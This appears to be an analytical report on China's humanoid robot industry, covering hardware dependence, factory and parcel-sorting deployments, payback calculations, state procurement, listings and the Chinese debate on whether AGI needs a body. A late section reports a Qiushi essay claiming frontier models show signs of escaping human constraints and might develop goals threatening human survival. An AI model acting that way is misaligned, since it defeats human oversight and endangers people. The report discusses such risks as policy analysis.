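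Isaac is a simulator in which a robot can practise and fall over thousands of times without damage. Unitree uses it to teach its robots complex movements, and Galbot used it to create a dataset of hand grasps. *AGIBOT Launches Open-Source LLM-Driven Simulation Platform Genie Sim 3.0* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) reports that AgiBot's simulation platform can generate tens of thousands of scenes within minutes and is built on Isaac. Many of the company's virtual tests therefore run on American software.

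The computer inside the robot is probably the easiest of the three to replace. It only has to run a finished model, and a VLA with a few billion parameters doesn't need the most powerful chips. Chinese companies also design self-driving chips, which do a similar job. XPeng puts its own Turing chips in its humanoid, and D-Robotics, a spin-off from the car-chip company Horizon Robotics, sells computers for robots. Robot makers that switch have to adapt their software to the new chip, so many stay with Jetson while they can get it.

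Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. It needs many processors with fast memory that can work as one. MERICS notes that Jetson's chips lack these features, so companies can't simply use them for training. Huawei and others are developing alternatives to Nvidia's data-centre chips, and robot companies are trying to manage with smaller models and more simulated data. It is unclear how far these efforts make up for the shortage that American export controls have caused.

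Neither Chinese nor American developers currently build their robots or control models alone. Nvidia relies on a Chinese partner for its reference humanoid, a standard design for other developers. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*, it is building the humanoid on a Unitree robot with hands from the Singaporean company Sharpa. Google trained Gemini Robotics 2.5's sense of touch on 5,000 hours of data from a Chinese source.

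### How big the gap is

Chinese founders who call the robot's brain the bottleneck have a financial interest in saying so, because the brain is also the product they want investors to fund. Hardware prices are falling, and the consultant Dermot McGrath says robot makers have concluded that their profits will have to come from software. UBTech has advertised pay of up to 124 million yuan (about $18 million) for a chief scientist to oversee its models.

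MERICS, which has less of a stake in the answer, concludes that China still looks to American research for breakthroughs and lacks foundational general models for robots. However, its main examples are Galbot's specialised models and AgiBot's GO-1, which dates from 2025. Spirit AI's newer result on RoboArena points to a small gap, at least between VLAs that anyone can test. The robotics consultant Georg Stieler thinks the leading American labs set a demanding standard, especially in how quickly robots learn and reuse skills, but he considers China's strongest start-ups credible competitors.

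The gap seems to depend on the type of model. Chinese companies are about level with the open American models in VLAs that practise a task and then repeat it. Generalist and Skild have the most impressive public demonstrations of learning a new task from one example, but X Square is working on the same skill and may be only months behind. The American advantage is probably largest in general models that plan, write code and build simulations, because compute matters most there.

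The balance between Chinese and American developers may shift as robot models grow. Today's VLAs are small partly because they have to fit on a robot, but planning models and world models can run on distant servers and use far more compute. Zhu Mingxuan, who leads robot AI development at the Chinese company JoyIn, expects the shortage of advanced chips to become a serious problem as robots become more capable.

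## What the robots do at work and who pays for them

Chinese companies have put humanoids to work in car plants, parcel centres, clothing factories and pharmacies. They publish little about how fast the robots work, how often they fail or how much help they need, and most of the available figures come from the makers. Humanoids on factory floors are probably still slower than people at most jobs. Sales have grown anyway, because many buyers want robots for research, shows or collecting training data, where they don't have to keep up with a worker.

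### Car plants and washing machines

The best-known measurement comes from UBTech. In January 2026 its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said that the Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). MERICS credits the company's founder with saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people, but the speaker seems to have been Tam, whose claim was more modest. A person also has to change the robot's hands between tasks, as Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. UBTech's target for 2027 is 80% of human productivity.

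There is little later evidence from UBTech's robots. In April 2026 a staff member at the Liuzhou training centre told Reuters that the humanoids there, which were still in training, did simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed or output and might catch up in two to three years, according to Daily Observer's *Humanoid robots aren’t ready to take jobs yet* (2026). In the same city, the carmaker Dongfeng Liuzhou Motor had 11 Walker S1 robots moving bins and sorting parts in a 200-square-metre practice area. People's Daily's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi* describes them as apprentices that would join regular production lines later.

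Zeekr's trial with UBTech hasn't led to a permanent role on the line either. Geely, Zeekr's parent company, told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line". It is hard to show that humanoids are useful in car plants because so much of the work is already automated. Xiaomi says that 91% of the assembly process at its Beijing car plant is automated, and it is training humanoids for some of the remaining tasks, such as installing nuts.

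UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with its plan to make 10,000 that year. It used both remote control and vision-language-action models for industrial tasks, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026). Some of the robots' output may therefore depend on human operators, but the company hasn't said how much.

Even less information is available on Midea. Besides Miro, which carries tubs at Jingzhou, the company has a six-armed humanoid, MIRO U, that supports assembly at its washing-machine plant in Wuxi. MERICS doesn't report MIRO U's speed, its error rate or how much human help it gets. Midea makes these robots and owns the plants, so the deployments are weak evidence that an outside customer would pay for the robots.

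### Parcels

Sorting parcels suits today's robots better than working in car plants. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the Beijing company Robotera, says that car plants need close to human performance, while a sorting centre can use a robot that manages 50 to 60% of it, according to Humanoid Guide's *Star Dynasty humanoids deploy at SF Express after RMB 4B raise*. Robotera's M7 has a humanoid upper body on a base instead of legs. It picks up a small parcel, turns it the right way, scans it and places it on the line that feeds an automatic sorter. It also removes oddly shaped items that could cause a jam.

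China Post, the state postal company, has 45 of these robots at its Hangzhou mail centre. Robotera says they handled 500 to 600 parcels an hour at first and later reached about 1,200 with accuracy above 90%. It adds that the higher rate came in specific tests and that the 45 robots may not all be able to sustain it day and night (VietNamNet, *45 robot hình người Trung Quốc xử lý 1.200 bưu kiện*). In November 2026 the company put the rate at over 1,500 an hour for each robot (Global Times, *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub*).

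Some reports don't make clear whether an hourly rate is for one robot or a group. Futurism's *Chinese Post Office Deploys Humanoid Robots to Sort Mail* treats 1,200 an hour as the combined output of the robots at a centre in Guangzhou. Luo (2026), in *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations*, reports that eight robots there fed 800 parcels an hour in August, with a goal of 1,600 by the second quarter of 2027, which would nearly match human workers. These figures are probably per robot, since Robotera (2026) calls 1,500 an hour comparable to an experienced worker. If so, the Guangzhou robots were working at about half human speed in August and had nearly caught up by November.

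That would be fast progress, but Robotera's claims don't fit together well. In November it reported an average of 1,500 an hour since the Guangzhou pilot began in March, which is hard to reconcile with 800 in August. In May it had claimed about 85% of human efficiency, according to Dr. Web's *Tausend Humanoide pro Quartal* (2026), though that figure may include the advantage of working around the clock.

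The error rate matters as much as the speed. At 1,200 parcels an hour, a robot with 90% accuracy would make 120 mistakes an hour, or one every 30 seconds. At 99%, it would make one every five minutes. CHIP's *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie* (2026) notes that there are no figures for output over a whole shift and raises the question of how often staff have to step in. The American company Figure AI ran a ten-hour contest in which an intern sorted 192 more packages than a similar robot, despite taking lunch and bathroom breaks.

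Robotera's robots now work at 11 postal hubs in eight cities in Guangdong. According to *Китайская Robotera рассчитывает отправить тысячи гуманоидных роботов сортировать посылки в 2027 году* (2026), the company plans to send thousands more to logistics centres in 2027, but Bloomberg's report of the plan names no sites or customers.

### One workstation at a time

The best results come from jobs at a single workstation. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from Aitu, a sewing technology company, that separate pieces of fabric at Chinese clothing factories. Aitu reports a 97% success rate for one category of product and one type of fabric. PIABOT Robotics says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error, or one task every 12.6 seconds. That result is still compatible with an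 error rate of up to about 0.13%. On a seat-belt line, the G2 also cut the time for tapping holes in a part from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.

A robot that does one job faster than a person still has to compete with other machines. The secretary-general of the Shenzhen Robotics Association told Reuters that conventional arms usually beat humanoids on uptime and reliability, the measures factory managers use. Humanoids and similar robots have a better chance where the objects vary too much for a fixed program. The Chinese company Galbot is placing wheeled robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen cities. These pharmacies stock 5,000 to 6,000 products. A robot succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes about a minute to pick and prepare an item, but Galbot hasn't timed it against a person.

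### When a robot pays for itself

Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, calculates that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan. It assumes that the robot replaces one worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and that the buyer wants the money back in two years. The sum is easy to extend to slower robots and longer hours:

payback in years = P / (W × s × n)

P is the price, W is the yearly cost of a worker, s is the robot's speed as a share of a person's, and n is the number of shifts it works each day. At MERICS's average price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, the results are:

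| Speed compared with a person | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 12.5–20.8 years | 6.3–10.4 years | 4.2–6.9 years |
| 50% | 7.5–12.5 years | 3.75–6.25 years | 2.5–4.2 years |
| 80% | 4.7–7.8 years | 2.3–3.9 years | 1.6–2.6 years |
| 100% | 3.75–6.25 years | 1.9–3.1 years | 1.25–2.1 years |

At half speed, a robot misses the two-year target even if it works around the clock. To meet it, the robot would have to cost 240,000 yuan or less. Morgan Stanley expects the average price of a humanoid to fall by 15% in 2026, which would bring a 300,000-yuan robot close to that price, at 255,000. At 80% speed, the cheaper robots already meet the target on three shifts. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, says in Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026) that 80% may be enough because robots need no breaks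 or holidays.

The extra shifts only help if the factory has work for the robot at night and the robot can keep going. UBTech told TechNode (2026) that full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours on a battery. Its new Walker S3 has two batteries that workers or the robot can swap without shutting it down. UBTech claims it can work for up to eight hours but has published no independent test results, according to Kiến Thức's *Robot hình người UBTech Walker S3 làm việc tối đa 8 giờ*. Robots that stay in one place have an advantage here. The M7, for example, can run on mains power.

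The formula also leaves out the wages of the people who look after the robots. If one worker minds four robots, each robot has to cover a quarter of a wage before it saves anything. A robot at half speed then saves a quarter of a wage per shift instead of half, which doubles every payback time in that row. If one worker minds two half-speed robots, they save nothing. Buyers therefore need the missing figures on human help to judge whether a robot will pay for itself.

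Aitu estimates that its fabric robot pays for itself in about 18 months. At Guotai's wage, a robot working one shift at human speed would have to cost 120,000 yuan to do this, or 240,000 yuan if it worked two shifts. State Grid, the state power company, plans to buy robots that state media reported would each save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. That is roughly 500,000 to 800,000 yuan, or the wages of six to ten Guotai workers. Grid maintenance is dangerous and probably better paid than factory work, but the estimate still looks optimistic.

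### Who buys them

The buyers fall into five groups, and only the last two depend heavily on the payback sum:

- Universities and laboratories buy robots to study and program them. At RoboCup 2026, an international robot football contest, almost all the teams used Chinese machines, according to a manager at a South Korean robot maker.
- Entertainment and rental companies hire out robots that dance at promotional events. The Chinese platform Sharebot says that a day's rent has fallen from about $1,500 in 2025 to between $440 and $600. At $500 a day, a robot that costs $25,000, Unitree's average price, would still earn back its price in 50 days, before the costs of staff and transport.
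- Data-collection centres buy robots to produce training data. Much of the money comes from local governments, as in Liuzhou.
- State companies buy robots for their own operations. China Post uses them for parcels, and State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs.
- Independent factories and shops include the clothing makers that are trying out Aitu's robots. Some customers are hard to classify. The delivery company SF, for example, uses Robotera's robots and also led a funding round for it.

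Counterpoint Research comes closest to ranking these groups. According to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), it expects industry and services to overtake entertainment, performance, data production and research as the main sources of demand over the next five years. This implies that most demand still comes from customers who don't use robots as workers. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis said in January that most Chinese humanoids went to government research centres.

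Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 completed tenders and found that Chinese governments at all levels spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million in the first half of 2025 and $6 million in the first half of 2024. The 2026 figure equals about 40% of the combined half-year revenue of AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech's humanoid business. That percentage isn't the state's share of the market, because the tenders also cover other suppliers and equipment, while the companies' revenue includes exports and robot dogs.

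Dependence on the state varies a good deal between companies. In the last quarter of 2025, UBTech won contracts with state companies worth at least $123 million, more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year. Unitree earned almost 44% of its core revenue abroad in 2025, according to *Unitree Aktie* (2026). The Standard's *Unitree swings to profit of 274m yuan in H1* (2026) reports that its net income was 274 million yuan in the first half of 2026, though profit excluding one-off items fell by 19%. Foreign sales are good evidence of real demand, but not necessarily of demand for robots as workers, since many of Unitree's robots are small models or robot dogs.

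### The listing slowdown

Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026 at 150.80 yuan a share. The shares reached 1,100 yuan that day and closed at 845. A month later they were 55% below their peak.

By then the securities regulator had begun to hold back other humanoid companies that wanted to list, using "window guidance", or informal instructions to banks and investment firms. Companies now have to show recurring revenue and either narrowing losses or real innovation, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026). Reuters' sources disagreed about how strict the policy was. One said listings had effectively stopped for the time being, and another described a slowdown without a formal ban, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). At least half a dozen companies, including AgiBot,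 X Square and Deep Robotics, were preparing to list.

The regulator's main concern is where the revenue comes from. A person close to investors told Reuters that local governments could supply 80 to 90% of the initial investment in data-collection centres and joint ventures with robot companies. Suppose a city and a robot maker set up a 100 million yuan centre and the city pays 85 million. If the centre spends 60 million on the maker's robots, the maker books 60 million in sales after investing 15 million. The sales are real, but the customer exists mainly because of public money. Such orders can help a company reach the revenue it needs to list. The same person estimated that some companies' valuations would fall by 60 to 70% without revenue from such centres.

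That estimate comes from one anonymous source and applies only to some companies. Shao Tianlan, who runs the robotics company Mech-Mind, has publicly made a similar accusation, adding that some companies rely on deals with related parties. His company competes for investors' attention, so he isn't neutral.

The share price has since recovered much of its loss. It fell as low as 404 yuan on 15 October, according to 24 часа's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026), but reached 708 on 23 November, after new support for the stock market and a government plan that encourages robots in elderly care. It then rose further, before dropping to about 756 on 1 December after China announced export controls on some robots. That is still five times the issue price, so investors haven't given up on the industry.

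### Two readings of state demand

The pessimistic reading is that public money hides a weak market. In November 2025 the planning agency warned of overcrowding and said that neither the technology nor the business models had matured. The analyst Poe Zhao told Reuters that the economics "do not support widespread deployment today". Tang Wenbin, the head of a Chinese robotics start-up, described much of what the public sees as "dancing disguised as working". Factories are still expanding. Lingyi iTech, a parts supplier, opened a plant in Beijing's E-Town zone in May 2026 with a first target of 10,000 robots a year and plans for 500,000 by 2030.

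Optimists see the state as buying early to get an industry through its unprofitable years, as it did with electric cars. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that waste is "part of the discovery mechanism", because many companies fail and a few strong ones survive. Some companies' results support this view. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) reports that UBTech's gross margin rose to 44.7% and its net loss shrank by 23%. Even if many robot makers go bankrupt, their suppliers could survive and keep selling to the rest of the world.

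But higher revenue fits either reading, because state orders also count as revenue. Repeat orders from customers who spend their own money would be better evidence. Robotera expanded from one Guangzhou pilot to 11 hubs, but the customer is a state company under pressure to adopt robots, so the expansion may not show that it was satisfied. Robotera's cooperation with DHL, which began in November, could become a clearer test.

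Early buying also has to achieve more for humanoids than it did for electric cars, because humanoids must become more capable as well as cheaper. On the available evidence, state buying has built the industry ahead of commercial demand, and parcel sorting is the first large job where that demand might catch up. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that robots work in single processes, and coordinated use across several tasks to start scaling between 2028 and 2030.

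### Jobs

A robot pays for itself by doing work that someone would otherwise be paid to do. A robot working three shifts at 80% of human speed does the work of 2.4 people. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) cites an estimate that about 70 million Chinese jobs, or 9.6% of the total, are at high risk from AI, and that AI is displacing jobs faster than it creates them. Youth unemployment was 15.6% in May 2026. MERICS worries most about China's nearly 300 million migrant workers, who typically have insecure jobs and no social safety net.

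Humanoids can't be responsible for much of this yet. Even if China makes 100,000 of them in 2026 and each works three shifts at half a person's speed, together they would do the work of 150,000 people, about 0.2% of the 70 million. The real number is far smaller because few of the robots can do production work. For now, conventional industrial robots and office software are the larger threat to jobs.

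Lou says that factories can't recruit or keep enough workers, and that far more garment workers retire or leave the industry each year than robots replace. Xiong Rong, a robotics professor at Zhejiang University, expects robots to create jobs in maintenance and debugging. Those jobs will need different skills, though, and a 50-year-old sewing-machine operator may not get one.

In 2025 a Chinese court ruled that adopting AI is not in itself a valid reason for dismissing a worker, and Beijing's labour bureau later published the decision as a model case. If other courts follow it, an employer that already has enough staff may have to wait for people to leave before a robot saves any wages. Employers that can't find workers would then recover the cost of a robot soonest.

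## The argument that general intelligence needs a body

Some of China's leading scientists think AI can't reach general intelligence through text and code alone and also has to act in the physical world. That gives them a reason to want robots even though few humanoids yet earn back their price by replacing workers. If the scientists are right, American labs are on an incomplete path to AGI, and China's robots are part of the race to reach it.

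The argument runs like this:

1. Language models learn from text, pictures and recordings that people made, so they know the world only at second hand.
2. Understanding comes from acting in the world and seeing what happens.
3. General intelligence requires that kind of understanding.
4. Therefore an AI can't become generally intelligent without interacting with the physical world.

A language model that has never touched a hot stove can give good advice about one because its training text contains many sentences about stoves and burns. Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist who co-directs Georgetown's Center for Neuroengineering, told Hannas and colleagues that words in these models "are not grounded in experiences of the real world". The model has to infer the words' meanings from how they relate to each other. He thinks this leaves it prone to misreadings and to hallucinations, which are false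 statements that sound plausible.

A robot gets a different kind of correction, from physical results rather than from what people have written. If it grips a cup too loosely, the cup falls. Hannas and colleagues list several benefits that should follow in theory, including fewer hallucinations and better social skills from dealing with people. Robots would also have a supply of data as large and varied as the world they work in. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, emphasises this last point. According to Qian, Wu thinks AI can't keep improving itself on a fixed body of data, because even a vast one contains only what people have already expressed.

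The conclusion doesn't follow from the second step alone. A program that writes code, runs it and reads the error message also acts and sees the result, without a body. The argument is incomplete without a reason why a system can learn something from the physical world that it can't learn from software, and Chinese scientists give different reasons.

### Three Chinese versions

According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024), Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University in 1978 became one of the first scientists in China to study AI. He criticizes most AI research for treating thinking as separable from the body and its surroundings. Qian describes three stages on the road to AGI: language models interact with people, software agents with the virtual world, and embodied AI with the physical world.

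When someone is preparing for a trip, a chatbot might suggest what to take, and the person corrects it. An agent might book the train, and the website rejects a wrong date. A robot might pack the suitcase, and the lid won't close. The source of the correction changes from a person to a computer system to physical objects. Zhang Bo's theory treats the software agents that American labs are building as a necessary stage on the way to AGI, so it gives China no reason to neglect them.

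Zhu Song-chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, bases his argument on child development. In an interview published as Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he describes an agent called Tong Tong, which learned to pick up and stack toys on a table in one small room. Zhu's team then gave it a whole room to walk around in, a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, and a family that later included a younger brother. The team went on to add a kindergarten and then a simulated town, where one task was apparently to find out who was responsible for a stray cat. According to Qian, the institute hopes that AI raised among people will build its own values from human examples.

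Tong Tong's body and home exist only in a computer, so Hannas and colleagues classify it as a simulator, a category Chinese researchers count as embodied AI. Zhu's version of the argument therefore requires some sort of body and environment, but it doesn't obviously require factories full of humanoids. Zhu is also critical of the companies in the AGI race, and says that most of the people in that race who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money.

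Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese model developer Z.ai, gives the version of the argument closest to engineering. He says you first build a brain that can handle language and images and judge the physical world. Then you give it hands and feet, so that it can predict what will happen, act, and compare the result with its prediction. The result comes back as a reinforcement signal, a score that determines which behaviour training strengthens. The model changes and acts again, closing the loop. Zhang said this shortly before Z.ai went public, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. But Qian finds the parts of this loop in the statements of many other Chinese founders and academics.

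The emphasis on feedback has older roots in China. Stokols's *China's Diverging AI Path* points to cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and societies use information to control themselves, which Chinese scientists and leaders took up widely in the 1980s. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen had already called it a "technology of organizational management" in 1978. But that interest was mostly in running a country, so it is weak evidence for a Chinese theory of how minds work. Its clearest products are "city brains" such as Hangzhou's, which adjusts traffic lights using data from cameras.

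### Scientists who disagree

Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is one of the best-known supporters of embodied AI. In 2023 he called embodied AGI "the next step of large language models". But according to Qian, he also maintains that large models will remain the foundation for everything that follows, including robots. On that view, a country that fell behind in language models would also have a weaker base for embodied AI.

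Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, named three paths to AGI in 2023:

- "information models", which depend on large amounts of data and compute
- embodied models
- brain emulation, or copying the workings of a biological brain

If all three could work, a body isn't strictly necessary, but Huang expects to reach AGI by connecting large models to the physical world.

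DeepSeek is the Chinese lab best known for pursuing AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company was betting on mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality, meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text. Qian sees no clear interest in embodied AI at the company.

Others doubt that AGI should be the goal. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks making AI available to everyone matters more than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says the US is seeking answers to philosophical questions while China applies AI to practical problems. Both positions are compatible with support for robots. In *From digital to embodied intelligence* (2026), an interview with Global Times, Gong welcomes AI's move into the physical world and ties it to sustainable development. A Chinese official can therefore back humanoid robots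 enthusiastically without holding any theory of intelligence.

The sharpest criticism comes from Xue Shaohua and Liu Xiaoli, two Chinese scholars who take the body seriously. In *The Grail Quest*, they call AGI an illusion and describe an "embodied–general" paradox. The paradox seems to be that a body fits its owner to one kind of environment, so the more intelligence depends on a particular body, the less general it should be. A fish's intelligence suits water, and a robot that learns through its own grippers learns about things that grippers can hold. Xue and Liu propose a more modest aim, AI that models its own surroundings and acts independently within them.

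Qian also suspects that the theory appeals to people in China because it suits the country's position. Chinese companies are at a serious disadvantage if AGI depends mainly on compute, but if it depends on robots and physical data, China's factories become an advantage and a slower timetable gives its chip industry time to improve. This doesn't make the theory false, and the same suspicion applies to American labs, which have plenty of chips and believe chips will decide the race.

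### What CSET counted

In a December 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues at CSET make the fullest case that China as a whole has embraced embodiment as a route to AGI. They draw on a timeline of policies and events, statements by scientists, and a count of academic papers.

The timeline runs from May 2023 to October 2025, and some of its entries concern AGI. Participants at the second China Embodied AI Conference, in March 2025, concluded that embodied intelligence was "an important technical path to achieve AGI". A month later Shanghai published a list of AGI tasks, and the first item was computing infrastructure for training robots. Other entries are ordinary industrial policy, such as Beijing's plan to deploy 10,000 robots. The timeline covers only embodied AI policy, so it can't show how much weight officials give embodied AI compared with language models, which would have a long timeline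 of their own.

The scientists differ in how strongly they argue that AI needs a body. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to develop sustainably. Lu Cewu and Wang He, whose definition the study uses, say that the lack of physical interaction has become a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Zhang Yaqin, who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, says that language models can't truly understand the physical world, but he proposes combining them with physical principles and structured knowledge. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science, wants China to explore several approaches, including embodiment.

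Hannas and colleagues see a "broad consensus" in these endorsements, though they call the statements a sample and don't quote DeepSeek's founder, Gong or Ren. The consensus is that a body would help, and far fewer of the scientists say that general intelligence is impossible without one. Agreement is easier to see on the limits of large models. The same group's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents a number of senior Chinese scientists who think it unwise to rely on these models alone.

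The team counted papers by searching titles and abstracts from January 2022 to September 2025 for "embodied AI", "embodied intelligence" and their Chinese equivalents, keeping those with at least one author based in China. The number rose steadily from the spring of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua had the most papers with 43, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17. Nine of the top 12 institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai.

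Forty-three papers in 45 months is very few for a university of Tsinghua's size, so the search probably missed a great deal of robotics research that used other terms. Part of the rise may come from researchers relabelling existing work with the fashionable phrase after it entered the Government Work Report. Without matching counts for language models or American papers, the figures can't show that Chinese researchers favour embodiment more than others do.

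The count also includes papers regardless of their aims, so one about network connections for robots counts as much as one about how to reach AGI. The telecoms company China Unicom, tenth on the list with 11 papers, is upgrading its mobile networks to support embodied AI as well as people, according to its deputy general manager.

Hannas and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that it is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will only produce more useful robots, because embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI". Their source for that caveat is Riesenhuber, the neuroscientist who also supplied the criticism of ungrounded words. He evidently thinks that language models lack something important and that giving them a body would not guarantee it.

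### Two meanings of one phrase

Shanghai's list of AGI tasks may not be about AGI, because the Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". The full phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that, like today's chatbots, handles many kinds of task without matching people at all of them.

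The 15th Five-Year Plan uses the same phrase. It says the government will encourage innovation in multimodal AI, software agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. This could mean that Beijing has adopted the goal of human-level AI, or that it wants more versatile software.

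Experts on Chinese policy disagree about what the phrase means, sometimes within one organisation. Hannas and colleagues say that people in China universally use it to mean AGI, but that its literal wording also implies practical use. A translator's note in another CSET publication says that both translations are possible and opts for "general purpose AI". One commenter on the forum post objects that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and cites an article arguing that AGI was not a goal then.

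Qian accepts the weaker reading for 2017 but rejects it for 2026. The 2026 plan goes on to promote general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. If that passage covers general-purpose models, the AI whose paths the drafters want to explore is presumably something else.

Recent usage in state media also supports her. A January 2026 dialogue in People's Daily, *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence*, discusses 通用人工智能 alongside superintelligence, which makes sense if the phrase means human-level AI. A China Daily interview, reprinted in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, defines AGI without reference to a body, as an "information processing tool" that approaches or reaches human intelligence.

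Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo have heard a definition of AGI that includes physical interaction. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed them on AI in April 2025. By Qian's account, he thinks an AGI must sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to them, as well as process data. His academic work is more cautious. *Embodied Intelligence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that AI should be able to interact with a complex and uncertain physical world. Its Chinese abstract calls embodied intelligence "one of the key paths" to AI's goals and credits large language models with speeding up its development.

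The plan's phrase therefore probably means AGI, but the commitment is weak. It takes up half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages and uses the verb "explore". By contrast, the AI Plus programme of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. However, one commenter on the forum post points out that five-year plans usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so even a short phrase can attract money.

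The Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that China's strategy serves long-term development and that only American companies are racing, as he writes in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. He found little evidence of a top-down AGI effort, though he acknowledged that he couldn't see into the defence sector, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that Beijing has treated AGI as a national objective since 2017 and is merging it with practical use. Both could be right about the documents they emphasise, since Chinese plans contain both an open-ended interest in AGI and firm targets for adoption.

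Neither reading supports the claim that Beijing has adopted the embodiment theory. The plan's sentence lists embodied intelligence as one of four technologies, alongside software agents and multimodal models. A government convinced that AGI needs a body would have no reason to list the four as equals.

### *Qiushi* and the intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that describes advanced AI very differently. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November.

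*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and the passage may represent the journal's own opinion. The passage is also brief, and most of the essay is about slow international rule-making, the gap between rich and poor countries, and foreign export controls. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but doesn't call for slower development.

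Other senior officials had recently put the emphasis elsewhere. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke notes that a 13 September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and influence operations, and didn't mention human extinction. Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). Two months is too short to tell whether *Qiushi* marks a change of policy or a difference in emphasis.

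The essay matters to the embodiment debate because the danger it describes doesn't depend on robots. Qing Yuan lists embodied intelligence among the fields that have made great leaps, but attributes continuous self-evolution to advanced autonomous agents and the signs of escape to frontier models. Continuous self-evolution is close to the American idea of recursive self-improvement, which Chinese company leaders have also begun to discuss openly. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai (also called Zhipu), whose chief executive described a loop with hands and feet, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

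### Mathematics without hands

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Claude has no body and was trained largely on the kind of second-hand descriptions that proponents of embodiment consider inadequate.

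If a model like that can help find such a proof, the broadest form of the argument, that a system without physical experience can't reason at the highest level, is hard to defend. Supporters can say that Claude got its grounding from people, because embodied humans wrote its training text and an embodied mathematician worked with it. But if text can convey enough grounding for a proof this difficult, a model can benefit from that grounding without having a body.

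Supporters have a better reply: mathematics is a special case. A proof can be checked by logic alone, without contact with the world, so success there needn't carry over to comforting a patient or judging whether a shelf will hold. Hannas and colleagues note that critics of language models often include social, emotional and motivational intelligence in their definition of human-level intelligence. Today's models clearly fall short of that. If the definition also includes physical skill, AGI needs a body by definition, and the argument is no longer evidence about how intelligence develops.

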